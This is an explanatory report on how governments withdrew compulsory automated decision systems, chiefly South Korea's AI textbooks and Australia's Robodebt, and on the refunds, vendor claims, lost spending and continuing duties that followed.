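# Reversals of mandatory government AI deployments and the liabilities they leave behind

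## What counts as a mandatory deployment, a reversal and a liability

Governments use software to help decide who receives a benefit, whom to investigate for fraud, how much home care a disabled person gets and which streets the police patrol. Over the past fifteen years or so, authorities in several countries have made such systems compulsory and later withdrawn them, because the systems harmed people, broke the law, worked badly or lost political support. After a withdrawal, people who repaid debts they never owed are due a refund, companies that built products for a promised market want their costs covered, and public bodies lose much of the money they spent on preparation.

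Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised welfare debts automatically, has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). South Korea spent 1.41 trillion won (about US$900 million) between 2023 and 2025 preparing AI textbooks that its schools no longer have to use, according to a state audit cited in Herald Business' *Publishers sue state over AI textbook reversal*. The Australian figure follows class actions over people's debts and the Korean one is a programme budget, so comparing them means little without definitions.

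In this report, an automated decision system is software that makes or shapes an official decision about a person. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a survey of systems that governments paused or cancelled, uses a slightly broader definition that includes any technical system designed to help or replace human decision making. South Korea's AI textbooks fit the narrower definition only loosely, since choosing a pupil's next exercise is hardly an official decision, but the state set out to impose them on schools in much the same way.

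### Mandatory for whom

A system can be mandatory for an office, for a citizen or, in a looser sense, for a market.

A deployment is mandatory when a higher authority requires an office, school or police force to use an AI system. South Korea's education ministry planned to make its AI textbooks mandatory and in November 2024 sent regional education offices a manual for mandatory selection, according to the audit findings in Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection*. In January 2025, as opposition grew in the National Assembly, the ministry let schools decide whether to use them that year, although the products legally remained textbooks until August.

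A deployment is mandatory for a citizen when the person cannot get a decision any other way. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the home-care hours of people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One of them wrote to ask the state to turn it off and go back to assessment by humans, a request the state could refuse. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, including this one. It studied decisions by organisations rather than by individual users because opting out is so often difficult or impossible.

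The market sense concerns vendors. On 19 October 2023, the Korean education ministry told publishers at a meeting that all schools would have to adopt the AI textbooks, according to Asia Business Daily. Such a statement may not create a contract, but companies hire staff and build products because of it.

From here on, "mandatory deployment" means a system that an authority requires its offices, schools or police to use, or whose decisions people cannot avoid. A promise to vendors does not by itself make a deployment mandatory, but it matters when an authority later withdraws the mandate and a court has to decide whether the companies were entitled to rely on that promise. Who bears the loss depends a good deal on who was bound. A benefit claimant who cannot avoid a wrong decision loses money or care, and a publisher loses its investment when its guaranteed market disappears.

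### Fixed rules, learned models and false positives

A fixed-rule system applies instructions that people wrote in advance, for example "reduce the payment by 50 cents for every dollar earned above the limit". A learned system gets its rule from past records. Developers give a training program past cases with known outcomes, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The model's output is often a risk score, a number or category that ranks people or places for checks or police attention.

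Newspapers tend to call both hand-coded rules and machine-learning models AI, and Johnson and colleagues include both in one study. Robodebt used hand-coded rules, applying a formula to tax records rather than a model trained on data. The two kinds of system can feel identical to the person who receives the letter.

Rules and learned models go wrong in different ways. A bad rule makes the same mistake about everyone in the same circumstances, so an agency that still has the data can rerun the calculation and list the people affected. A learned model's errors vary from case to case in ways that depend on its training records. Working out who would have had a different result may require both the old version of the model and the old data, and an agency that has kept neither will struggle to correct the errors.

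Either kind of system can produce false positives, which are people it flags who did nothing wrong. The false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent people who are flagged, is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who are innocent. A hypothetical agency has 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 owe it money. Its software flags 90 per cent of those who owe money (900 people) and 5 per cent of those who owe nothing (4,950 people). The false-positive rate is only 5 per cent, but about 85 per cent of the 5,850 people flagged owe nothing.

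In general, if a share p of all claimants owe money, the software flags a share s of them, and it also flags a share f of everyone else, then the proportion of flags that are wrong is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp].

When p is small, the first term is much larger than the second even if f is low. Fraud and overpayment are usually uncommon among claimants, so most of the people a system flags can be innocent even when its accuracy figures are respectable. The consequences depend on what happens after a flag. If an official examines each one before the agency acts, the invented agency has carried out 4,950 unnecessary checks, some of them intrusive. If the software sends out debt notices automatically, the agency has 4,950 debts to cancel or refund.

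### Pausing, downgrading, replacing and abolishing

A reversal is a decision to abolish, suspend, replace or downgrade a system that an authority has already adopted. A suspension stops use during a review or court case, though contract and staff costs may well continue. A downgrade keeps the system available but removes its compulsory or official status, as when South Korea's National Assembly reclassified the AI textbooks as supplementary material in August 2025. A replacement moves the task to different software or back to human staff, so the service continues and the authority may pay for two systems during the changeover. Abolition ends the automated process without replacing it.

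Repair does not count as a reversal. Johnson and colleagues distinguish repair from abandonment by purpose. Repair is meant to improve a system that stays in operation, whereas abandonment ends that piece of automation altogether. An agency that lets its social workers override a screening tool has repaired it. Some cases are harder to classify. Redden and colleagues record that Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using its MiDAS system for automated fraud assessments, which is narrower than switching MiDAS off. It still counts as a reversal because the automated finding of fraud ended.

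Researchers disagree about how much the motive matters. Johnson and colleagues define abandonment as stopping because of harm or potential harm. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, object that this leaves out systems that organisations drop for lack of money, staff or interest. They define abandonment as a decision to stop building or using a system, and treat it as neither good nor bad in itself. The broader definition suits government mandates better. The Korean downgrade followed political opposition and complaints about cost and preparation, so a definition based on harm to pupils would be hard to apply to it, though the publishers' losses are the same under either definition.

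This report counts a reversal only if it came after the system launched, which is a stricter definition than those in the research. Chappidi and Singh include projects that stop before launch, and Redden and colleagues' list of 61 paused or cancelled systems includes bans that came before any known use. Such decisions can waste development money, but they don't result in claimants being wrongly treated.

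A court defeat is not yet a reversal, because the government can appeal. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting for a social relief grant unconstitutional and invalid, but the government appealed, and the case was still on its way to the Supreme Court of Appeal in August 2026. A product can also remain in use elsewhere after a reversal in one place. Dozens of US police departments used the crime-forecasting software PredPol, and some dropped it while others kept it.

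### Four kinds of liability

In this report, a liability is an obligation or loss that remains after the reversal, whether or not a court has ordered payment. Accountants use the word more narrowly, for what an organisation still owes, and would call money already spent on an abandoned project a loss. The wider meaning is needed because much of the cost of a failed mandate is money that nobody owes.

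**Money owed to people wrongly treated.** This has two parts. Restitution gives back what the government took without a legal basis. Compensation pays for the harm that the taking caused. Someone who repaid A$3,000 they never owed should get A$3,000 in restitution, whether or not they suffered; compensation depends on what happened to them afterwards, and somebody has to assess it. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* keeps the two apart, listing A$475 million for harm in addition to the debts that the government refunded or reduced to zero. (Reducing an unpaid debt to zero sends no cash to anyone, though the government gives up money it had expected to collect.)

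Official statements do not always distinguish compensation from repayment. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Australia's Attorney-General, Rowland, described the first settlement as compensation although, on her own account, it consisted of repayments and interest. Interest is hard to classify because it pays people for the time they went without their money. It is safer to count it separately, as the news and analysis site The Conversation does, listing A$112 million in interest on top of A$751 million in repaid debts.

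**Claims between government and vendor** can run in either direction. A company may sue over reliance loss, meaning money it spent because it trusted an announced policy, as more than ten Korean publishers did in June 2026. A government may sue a supplier whose product failed, or may let the matter drop. The *Delegated Authority Guidance* from HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, defines an extra-contractual payment as one made to a supplier who has no right to it under the contract but might persuade a court otherwise. A claim "waived or abandoned" is money that a department could have pursued but chose not to.

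**Public spending that no one can recover.** HM Treasury separates constructive losses from fruitless payments. In a constructive loss, the department was right to spend the money at the time, but the purchase later proved unnecessary or failed to bring the expected benefit, often because policy changed. An example would be licences that a ministry properly bought for a system that parliament then abolished. A fruitless payment is one the department had to make because of an obligation it should have avoided. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Public Finance Manual* states that the recipient is entitled to the money "even though nothing of use will be received in return". A monthly fee that continues after the system is switched off because nobody gave notice would be a fruitless payment.

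These British categories are not binding in South Korea or Australia, but they help in interpreting a headline total. For example, South Korea spent 1.41 trillion won on preparation, but if schools can still use some of what it bought, the money spent on those items is not lost.

**Continuing duties** include redoing the wrong decisions, answering the people affected and keeping the records that make this possible. Robodebt ended in 2019, but the law firm that administers its latest settlement expects to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. The Commonwealth has agreed to pay up to A$60 million just for running the settlement scheme. An authority that deletes a system's data when it switches the system off may save on storage but lose the means of correcting its mistakes.

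### Losses without a court order

Counting only what judges have ordered governments to pay would miss most of the subject, although those figures are public and final. Even the A$475 million for Robodebt's victims came from an agreement between the parties, which a Federal Court judge then approved as fair and reasonable. British departments may settle a claim without a judgment if they meet several conditions, including legal advice that their chance of winning is 50 per cent or less. They can also make ex gratia payments when they have no legal liability but the responsible official judges that paying is right. They must report any loss above £300,000 in their annual accounts, whether or not anyone has sued.

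Companies' losses can also exist without a legal ruling on who is liable for them. Korean publishers that had hired specialists for the AI textbooks were struggling to recover their investment and cutting developers' jobs in November 2026, according to *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (박, 2026), an article in the technology newspaper *Electronic Times*. Four months earlier, a Seoul court had dismissed two publishers' suit against the ministry's decision to let schools choose whether to use the textbooks, without ruling on the merits, as reported in 이데일리's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"* (2026). Whether the state should compensate the publishers is a separate question from whether they lost money, and so is the amount, which the companies have reason to estimate high.

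IPSASB's *Accounting for Contingencies and Financial Guarantees* (2026), a staff paper from the board that sets international accounting standards for public bodies, sorts possible payments by how likely and how measurable they are. If the chance of paying is remote, the accounts need not mention it. If the obligation is only possible, or if it exists but payment is not probable or nobody can estimate the amount reliably, it is a contingent liability and belongs in the notes. If the obligation exists, payment is probable and the amount can be estimated reliably, it is a provision, and the government must record it as a liability on its balance sheet. A damages claim over a cancelled system can therefore go unreported at first, then appear in the notes, and then become a recorded liability while the lawsuit is still running, so anyone who reads only the balance sheet will learn of it late.

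### The main cases

The years for Michigan, the Netherlands, Los Angeles and Durham come from Redden and colleagues, who date Robodebt from 2016. SBS and The Conversation date it from 2015, and The Conversation counts several versions of the scheme.

| Place and system | Purpose | Kind of system | Years | Form of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI textbooks | Teaching school subjects | AI software meant to adapt lessons to each pupil | 2025 | Downgrade to optional material |
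| Australia, Robodebt | Finding and collecting welfare overpayments | Fixed rule | 2015–2019 | Abolition |
| Michigan, MiDAS | Detecting unemployment benefit fraud | Fixed rules | 2013–2015 | Abolition of automated fraud findings |
| Netherlands, SyRI | Detecting benefit fraud | Risk model that the government kept secret | 2014–2020 | Abolition |
| England, exam grading | Setting grades after the pandemic stopped exams | Fixed formula | 2020 | Replacement by teachers' grades |
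| Arkansas, RUGs | Allocating hours of home care | Fixed rules | About three years, from 2016 | Withdrawal after a state court ruling |
| Los Angeles, LASER | Picking out people and places for police attention | Fixed points formula and crime maps | 2011–2018 | Abolition |
| Los Angeles, PredPol | Forecasting where crime would happen | Learned from crime records | 2009–2020 | Abolition |
| Durham, England, HART | Estimating whether arrested people would reoffend | Learned from custody records | 2016–2020 | Abolition |

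## South Korea's AI textbooks, a school mandate withdrawn by law

In January 2023 South Korea's education ministry announced that AI textbooks would enter classrooms in 2025. It published the details that June in a draft plan, *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안(안)* (2023). The ministry wanted to make school lessons more like one-to-one tuition, which helps pupils most but is impossible for a teacher with a full class. It also hoped parents would spend less on private tutoring. Many use hagwons, tutoring institutes whose fees put poorer pupils at a disadvantage, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education*.

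An AI textbook would first test what a pupil already knew, then choose exercises based on the result and on records of study time, right and wrong answers, and skipped material. A child who kept getting subtraction wrong would go back to the missing step, while one who had finished the topic might get a discussion or essay task. Teachers would see the results on a dashboard and could rearrange the content, and parents would have their own dashboard. The ministry left the engineering to publishers and promised them datasets for training their models, so it expected the software to learn from data and not rely only on fixed rules.

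The AI textbooks would first cover maths, English and informatics, along with Korean for pupils in special education, and several more subjects would follow by 2028. The ministry left out the first two years of primary school and subjects such as music and physical education. Korean schools already had digital textbooks, but in 2022 only 15.2 per cent of middle-school pupils and 8.7 per cent of high-school pupils had opened the software for reading them. In the plan, officials listed this low use as a weakness of the existing textbooks, along with content that differed too little from the printed book.

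### Building for a guaranteed market

For the older digital textbooks the state had reimbursed development costs. For the AI textbooks it switched to annual subscriptions, and the ministry's plan contains a draft formula for the fee that a publisher would propose:

fee = C / (N × S), where S = 400,000 / m.

C is the total cost of content, AI systems, cloud services and maintenance, and N is the number of years the publisher expects the textbook to last. S is the expected number of subscribers, which the ministry took to be the roughly 400,000 pupils in a year group divided by m, the number of publishers. Regional education offices would then negotiate the price. The formula assumes that every pupil in the year group has an AI textbook from one of the publishers. If only a third do, the same fee brings in about a third of the money, while the cost of writing the content and building the system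 stays the same.

Publishers had grounds to expect every school to adopt the textbooks, because the ministry told them in October 2023 that adoption would be mandatory. The ministry had opened the certification process on 31 August 2023 and handed out development guidelines, but it supplied the key technical specifications only in December, according to Asia Business Daily's account of the later state audit. By then, almost half the development period had passed, since the ministry's timetable gave publishers until May 2024 to finish. Publishers had to redesign systems they had already begun.

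The ministry decided in seven internal meetings to introduce the textbooks. It held 22 more meetings, including forums and workshops, around the announcements of February and June 2023, but auditors found that it never asked pupils, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the textbooks, or whether to make them mandatory. The June plan did provide for workshops with all three groups on the product's design.

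The ministry proposed amending a presidential decree so that the software would legally count as a textbook. Its draft, 교육부's *교과용도서에 관한 규정 일부개정령안* (2023), defined digital textbooks and added a technical review to the existing content review. In late 2024, the ministry showed reporters 76 certified products, according to The Korea Herald's *AI textbook in classrooms*.

### Optional before the first day of term

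In 2024 the National Assembly passed a bill removing the AI textbooks' official status, before any class had used one. The bill would have left their use up to each school principal, and the education minister warned of "significant confusion in schools", according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). The acting president, Choi Sang-mok, vetoed the bill, but in January 2025 the education ministry let schools decide whether to use the textbooks that year.

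Schools did not have to use AI textbooks when classes started in March, although many accounts describe the programme as compulsory. Herald Business, for instance, writes that schools had to use the product while it was a textbook. That is the general rule for Korean textbooks, but the ministry had suspended it for AI textbooks. They were already optional when the August 2025 law removed their official status and the funding that came with it.

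| Period | Legal status | Did schools have to use it? | Who paid the subscription? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to January 2025 | Planned as a textbook | Yes, from March 2025 | Education offices, under the ministry's plan |
| January to August 2025 | Textbook | No | Ministry and education offices |
| From 14 August 2025 | Educational material | No | The school, unless its education office helped |

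In mid-February 2025, 3,857 of 11,921 schools, about a third, had chosen an AI textbook or planned to, according to ministry data in The Asia Business Daily's *Low Adoption Rate of AI Digital Textbooks... Daegu Achieves 100%*. Only 2,027 had completed the process, the same newspaper reported in *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts, 17% of Schools Nationwide*.

### Why every school in Daegu signed up

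The share of schools on the list varied widely by region. All 466 schools in the city of Daegu were on it, compared with 8 of 105 in Sejong, the administrative capital. The share was 44 per cent in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, and 9 per cent in South Jeolla.

The ministry's count showed 100 per cent adoption in Daegu, although in mid-February only about half of the city's schools had finalised their adoption. Schools deciding independently would be unlikely to all choose the textbooks, so the regional education office's policy probably mattered a great deal. Other regional offices took the opposite line. Seoul's office accepted no applications for the second semester while the law was in doubt, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Redefined as 'Educational Materials'*.

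Baek Seung-a, a Democratic Party lawmaker, argued at a parliamentary hearing in October 2025 that Daegu could not have reached 98.9 per cent adoption in the first semester without coercion or pressure, when other regions averaged 29.5 per cent. Her figures, reported by Break News in *대구 AIDT 채택률 1위 ‘강제 논란’* (2025), don't prove that anyone gave an order, but they show that adoption led to little actual use. Some 99 per cent of Daegu's pupils had accounts on the platform, but the rate of actual access was 14.2 per cent in the third year of primary school and 7 per cent in the first year of high school.

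The prospect of losing funding may also have put pressure on the reluctant regions. A week before term, the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union accused the ministry of planning to cut special grants wherever adoption was below 15 per cent. Gwangju's superintendent said the grant for digital tutors, who help in class, would be halved, and the grant for each "digital leading school" would fall from 30 million to 10 million won. The ministry denied any uniform cut. It said it was adjusting projects designed for compulsory use and would send more tutors where more schools had signed up, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If AI Textbook Adoption Rate Is Low, Special Support Cut?*. The dispute came too late to explain the gap between Daegu and Sejong, which was already visible in mid-February.

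### What auditors found in the usage logs

The National Assembly requested an audit in February 2025. The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, examined the ministry and related bodies in June and published its findings on 17 December. It measured use through access records from schools that had chosen the textbooks, from March to the end of May, excluding holidays. Averaged across grades and subjects, 8.1 per cent of pupils had used an AI textbook on ten or more days, and 60 per cent had never logged in. Use was lowest in first-year high-school English, where 72.8 per cent had never logged in.

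Ten days is a low threshold for a textbook, since a pupil who opened the software once a week would normally have reached it in the period of about thirteen weeks. Publishers reply that schools began using the products in earnest only in May. If they are right, a pupil would have needed more than two days a week in that month to reach ten, and the 8.1 per cent is weaker evidence of how teachers would have used the textbooks over a full year. The objection affects the 60 per cent figure much less, because a single log-in before June was enough to exclude a pupil from it. Both percentages leave out the two-thirds of schools that had declined the product.

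The auditors also surveyed 513 English and maths teachers at adopting schools between 18 and 29 July. Of these, 85.5 per cent had never used the AI textbook or had given it up. In high schools, only 5.4 per cent were still using it. The most common reason, given by 53 per cent, was that it was a digital copy of the printed book without much added benefit. Ministry officials had recorded almost the same complaint about the previous generation in 2023. Some teachers may have seen little point in persisting because the Assembly was about to vote on the textbooks' status, but that would not explain their low opinion of the content.

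By contrast, a survey by the Korea Textbook Association and publishers found that more than 75 per cent of teachers who actively used the textbooks considered them useful, according to Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025). The two results are compatible because teachers who dislike a product tend to stop using it, so a survey of active users misses them. The association's figure suggests that the software suited a minority, which might have justified offering it as an option. It is weak evidence of how well the software would have worked for the average teacher under a mandate.

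### What "no pilot" means

The auditors criticised the ministry for introducing the textbooks without a pilot, but other sources mention several trials. Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, describes the whole first semester of 2025 as a pilot, and the English report of the audit calls the adopting schools "pilot schools".

The ministry had planned a "field-suitability review" from September 2024 to February 2025. Teachers from national schools, several hundred digital leading schools and a specially trained group would check whether the products were stable and fitted into lessons. But schools were due to choose their textbooks in September and October 2024, too early for most of the findings to influence them. Certification, due by August 2024, also slipped by several months. Herald Business reports that the auditors judged the reviews that did take place insufficient.

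A "pilot operation" for education offices, adopting schools and teachers also took place early in 2025. The ministry first scheduled it for 22 January to 21 February, then changed the dates three times because schools were late in choosing textbooks and fee negotiations dragged on, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbook Pilot Operation Date Changed Three Times*. At best, teachers had a few weeks to try products their schools had already chosen.

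The ministry committed every school without first trying finished products in a limited number of classrooms and checking the results. The auditors' first recommendation supports this reading, since they advised the ministry to use pilots to verify effectiveness and find problems whenever it introduces a new type of textbook. The ministry had tried its earlier digital textbooks in 296 research schools between 2014 and 2017 before extending them to ordinary schools. For the AI version, it planned to have 880 teachers monitor the products from March 2025, when classes would already depend on them.

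The other two recommendations are that technical standards come before the certification notice and that the ministry consult education offices before adding to their costs.

### How a definition removed the funding

After the Democratic Party came to power in 2025, it reintroduced an updated version of the vetoed bill. The National Assembly passed it on 4 August, and it took effect on promulgation ten days later. The amendment defined textbooks in the Elementary and Secondary Education Act itself, limiting them to printed books and e-books and excluding "learning support software using intelligent information technology", in Choi's translation. A future minister would need parliament to amend the law again to restore the software's old status, because a decree cannot override the Act.

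The change affected schools through their budgets. While the products were textbooks, the ministry and education offices helped to pay for them. Educational material has no legal claim on public money, and a school that wants it needs the approval of its management committee and usually has to pay for it itself. Subscriptions cost between 52,500 and 90,500 won a year (roughly US$38 to US$65) for each textbook. Publishers said that the price could approach 100,000 won once the subsidy ended, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'*. The head of the publisher Chunjae Textbook predicted that adoption would fall to 3 per cent at most. He had an interest in raising concern, but a computer science teacher who spoke to Choi was hardly more hopeful. Some schools, however, had already set aside subscription money for the autumn.

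The law still allowed regions to pay for the software. According to Baek, Daegu budgeted an extra 5.1 billion won after the downgrade, while other education offices cut back. Pupils' access now depended even more on their region, although the programme was meant to even out differences between families.

### Counting the public and private money

Reports from the summer of 2025 often put public spending at 1.2 trillion won, a figure publishers were using before auditors calculated 1.41 trillion. The budget attached to the June 2023 plan was only about 25 billion won because it covered central data systems, developer support, certification and research, but not subscriptions or the cost of preparing schools.

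Better networks and trained teachers also serve other digital lessons. In May 2024 the ministry announced 96.3 billion won for school digital infrastructure, with 1,200 digital tutors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education Invests 96.3 Billion KRW to Establish Foundation*. Certification of products that no longer count as textbooks is much harder to reuse. Without a breakdown of spending by how reusable it is, the auditors' total is an upper limit on the public loss from preparation.

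Subscriptions would have cost far more in the long run. The audit gives estimates of 336.1 billion won for 2025, 542.1 billion for 2026, 863.4 billion for 2027 and 1.0732 trillion for 2028, or about 2.81 trillion over four years. In 2024 the National Assembly Research Service had estimated the four-year cost at between 1.93 trillion and 6.62 trillion won. The ministry intended education offices to pay out of their general grants and told their superintendents so without consulting them. The reversal spared the offices most of this expense, so the projections do not belong in a total of money lost, but they help explain why some superintendents were unenthusiastic.

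Publishers say they invested 800 billion won in development, content, platforms, preparation for certification, and sales and operations staff. Their joint damages claim is much smaller, at 200 billion won, although individual claims may grow. Adding the 800 billion to the public total would count some money twice if any of the public spending reached publishers as subscription fees.

### Too little time or too little preparation

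Publishers argued that parliament had scrapped the textbooks before anyone could know whether they worked. At a rally outside the National Assembly in July 2025, they pointed out that pupils had used the products properly for less than two months. The head of Chunjae Textbook wanted to extend the trial by a year and cited surveys showing better engagement and confidence in class. Hwang Geunsik, chair of the Textbook Development Committee, saw no reason to settle the matter within a month of a new government taking office. He also warned that AI teaching would now be available only to families who could pay privately.

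The argument that politics played a part has some merit. The Assembly first voted to remove the AI tools' status as textbooks in 2024, when there was no evidence from classrooms. It then asked for an audit, but passed the final law four months before the auditors reported. The programme was a flagship of President Yoon Suk Yeol's government and lost ground as his presidency did. He declared martial law in December 2024, and his impeachment and an election followed.

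Critics had been raising objections since well before the change of government. In *Issues and challenges of creating a safe digital learning environment for students*, a paper for a February 2024 forum, Jeong (2024) focused on privacy and the protection of pupils' data. Under the plan, the textbooks were to record test results, how long a child concentrated and which topics the child skipped, which may explain this focus. Once classes began, software faults and factual errors disrupted lessons, and teachers reported more work rather than less, according to Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea*. 박 and 송 (2025) argued in *AIDT 교육의 비판적 고찰* that the textbooks lacked a connection with direct experience and could hold back children's thinking. They recommended using the textbooks only as a supplement until there had been enough discussion and preparation.

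Neither side had good evidence about learning. Log-ins show whether pupils opened the software, and satisfaction surveys show whether teachers liked it, but neither measures whether pupils learned more. The publishers were therefore right that nobody had shown the textbooks to be ineffective. But their argument for proper verification also applies to the original mandate, under which every school would have started in March 2025 without any results. A limited trial would have shown whether the critics were right, and publishers would have learned the size of their market before hiring enough staff to supply every school.

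### Schools and publishers by late 2026

The ministry kept pursuing AI in classrooms after the Assembly's vote. Within days it went ahead with a conference on AI-based teaching in Daejeon. In August 2026, in a press release about new AI courses, it announced textbooks about AI, which do not revive the adaptive software. Teachers will write materials for 16 AI subjects, six for primary schools, two for middle schools and eight for high schools, and classes will use them from March 2028.

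The publisher Chunjae Textbook began restructuring in March 2026, and people inside the company expected hundreds of job cuts. Management blamed losses from the policy change. Visang Education and i-Scream Edu offered voluntary redundancy and reassigned staff, and Woongjin Thinkbig left the AI textbook business, according to Herald Business.

By November 2026 companies were also hiring less and cutting back on research. Visang Education spent about 28.2 billion won on research in the first nine months of the year, 37.3 per cent less than a year earlier, and i-Scream Media spent about 4.9 billion won, a fall of 66 per cent, as 박 found in their regulatory filings. Sales and operating profit rose at both companies over the same period. Part of the drop may reflect the end of an unusually expensive development project, since publishers need fewer engineers once a product is finished. But the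 original timetable had new AI textbooks coming out every year until 2028, and publishers would have needed many of those engineers to build them. The government has introduced no new support programme for the industry, and a bill to promote educational technology has stalled in the National Assembly.

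## Debts calculated by formula in Australia and Michigan

Australia's Robodebt was an automated system for finding overpaid welfare benefits, and Michigan's MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) was one for finding unemployment benefit fraud. Both applied fixed rules that relied on income averaging, which spreads earnings evenly over a long period to estimate what someone earned in each shorter one. Both also treated a failure to respond as grounds for a decision, so claimants who didn't open an official letter could end up in debt.

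### From tax record to debt notice

Australians on income-tested benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits office, which used that fortnight's earnings to calculate each payment. Employers also reported each person's wages to the tax office, but only as a total for a longer period, often a whole financial year.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judgment approving the first class action settlement, describes how Robodebt compared the two records. Software divided the tax office's income total equally among the fortnights under review and checked the result against what the person had reported. If the averaged income suggested an overpayment, the department automatically sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income by a set date. If the person did not reply or gave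 too little evidence to explain the difference, the software treated the averaged amount as their real income, recalculated the benefit and issued a debt notice.

The letters reversed the usual burden of proof by making recipients show that they did not owe the debt. They often had to find payslips from a job they had left years before, because the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the summary of the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. If people did not pay, the government could deduct money from later benefits, keep their tax refunds or take money from their bank accounts. It also used private debt collectors. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people.

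### A worked example

A single person with no children earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13 while on Newstart, the unemployment benefit of the time. From 20 September 2017 the full payment was A$538.80 a fortnight, according to YourLifeChoices, an Australian retirement website. The first A$104 of fortnightly earnings did not reduce it. Each dollar between A$104 and A$254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$254 by 60 cents. The calculation for earlier years was very similar. The same two rates had applied since July 2006, when the first A$62 was exempt, according to the Australian Government's *More generous income tests* (2005).

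The person correctly reports no income while on Newstart and receives 13 × A$538.80 = A$7,004.40. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages out at A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. At that income the reduction would be

0.50 × (254 − 104) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 254) = 75 + 447.60 = A$522.60,

leaving a payment of A$16.20. The software therefore finds an overpayment of A$522.60 in each of the 13 fortnights on Newstart. The total is A$6,793.80, or 97 per cent of the benefit, and the person owes none of it.

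The example assumes that the employer's record covers the whole year. If the employer had given the right leaving date and the software had used it, the wages would have been counted only in the 13 fortnights worked, and there would have been no debt. Accurate dates would not help a casual worker who stays on one employer's books through months with no work. The social policy professor Peter Whiteford pointed out in The Conversation that students were also at risk because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Someone who worked from July and began a course in February could have half a year's wages spread into their months of study.

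Averaging can also favour the claimant. A person who earned nothing for 13 fortnights, then went on Newstart and hid earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight for the next 13, would average A$500 a fortnight. The software would calculate a debt of A$2,893.80, but the true overpayment would be A$6,793.80.

### Why an average is not evidence

The benefit rules applied to each fortnight's income. To claim a debt, officials needed some basis for believing that a person had earned more in particular fortnights than they reported. A yearly total divided by 26 cannot provide that basis. In the worked example, the person did not earn A$1,000 in any fortnight.

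Inaccuracy and illegality were separate problems with the same cause. Some people had under-reported their income, and for some of them the average may have been close to the truth, but their debts were still invalid if the government had no other evidence. The law did not forbid averaging altogether. Under declarations the Federal Court of Australia made in 2021, a debt was invalid if officials relied only on tax office data and had no other evidence, such as signs that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. A contract for fixed weekly hours might have been enough evidence.

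In its defence, the government admitted that averaging gave it no legal basis for the debts, but argued that it could keep the money of people who had in fact been overpaid for other reasons. The parties settled on the first day of the trial in November 2020, so no judge ruled on that argument. Some of the letters led to lawful debts. About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action had debts that officials had calculated largely from payslips, bank statements and other information those people supplied.

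The government had already admitted illegality in an earlier test case. It had raised a debt against Deanna Amato, added a penalty fee and taken her tax refund, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019). On 19 November 2019, a week after her lawyers filed their submissions, news broke that the department would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. Victoria Legal Aid reports that the government conceded the key points in a letter to the Federal Court on 25 November. Two days later the court made orders, agreed by both sides, that described the conclusion that Amato owed a debt as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as quoted by Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Because the government conceded, the court never heard a full argument for the scheme.

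### The legal advice and the Cabinet proposal

The government had received advice on this problem five years earlier. The Department of Human Services paid benefits and designed Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law. According to the Law Society Journal's account of the Royal Commission, Human Services first described the scheme in an internal minute in June 2014, without identifying legislation as an obstacle, and told Social Services about the scheme in October. In November, Social Services received legal advice that averaging did not accord with the legislation. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

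By February 2015, Human Services knew that Social Services believed the law would have to change, because officials included this in a minute to ministers. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed the minute on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary legislation. By 3 March, they had a draft proposal for Cabinet that said no legislation was needed and mentioned neither legal risk nor averaging. It also gave an assurance that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income, which the Royal Commission found to be false. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes these findings at length.

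Ministers wanted savings, and the package containing Robodebt was supposed to produce A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. New legislation would have taken time and exposed the method to debate in parliament. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes remarked on how rushed the scheme was and how little interest anyone had shown in its legality. She also found that officials had acted dishonestly to conceal its lack of a legal basis.

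Holmes concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should then have abandoned it or changed it drastically. By then, many people had criticized it publicly. Whiteford told ANU Reporter, his university's magazine, that when he noticed the use of averaging in 2017, he thought officials "can't possibly have done that". Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, responded to critics partly by using information about benefit recipients in the media, which Holmes called an abuse of his power. In 2018 the head of Human Services raised doubts about the scheme's legality with the department's chief lawyer, but it ran for another year.

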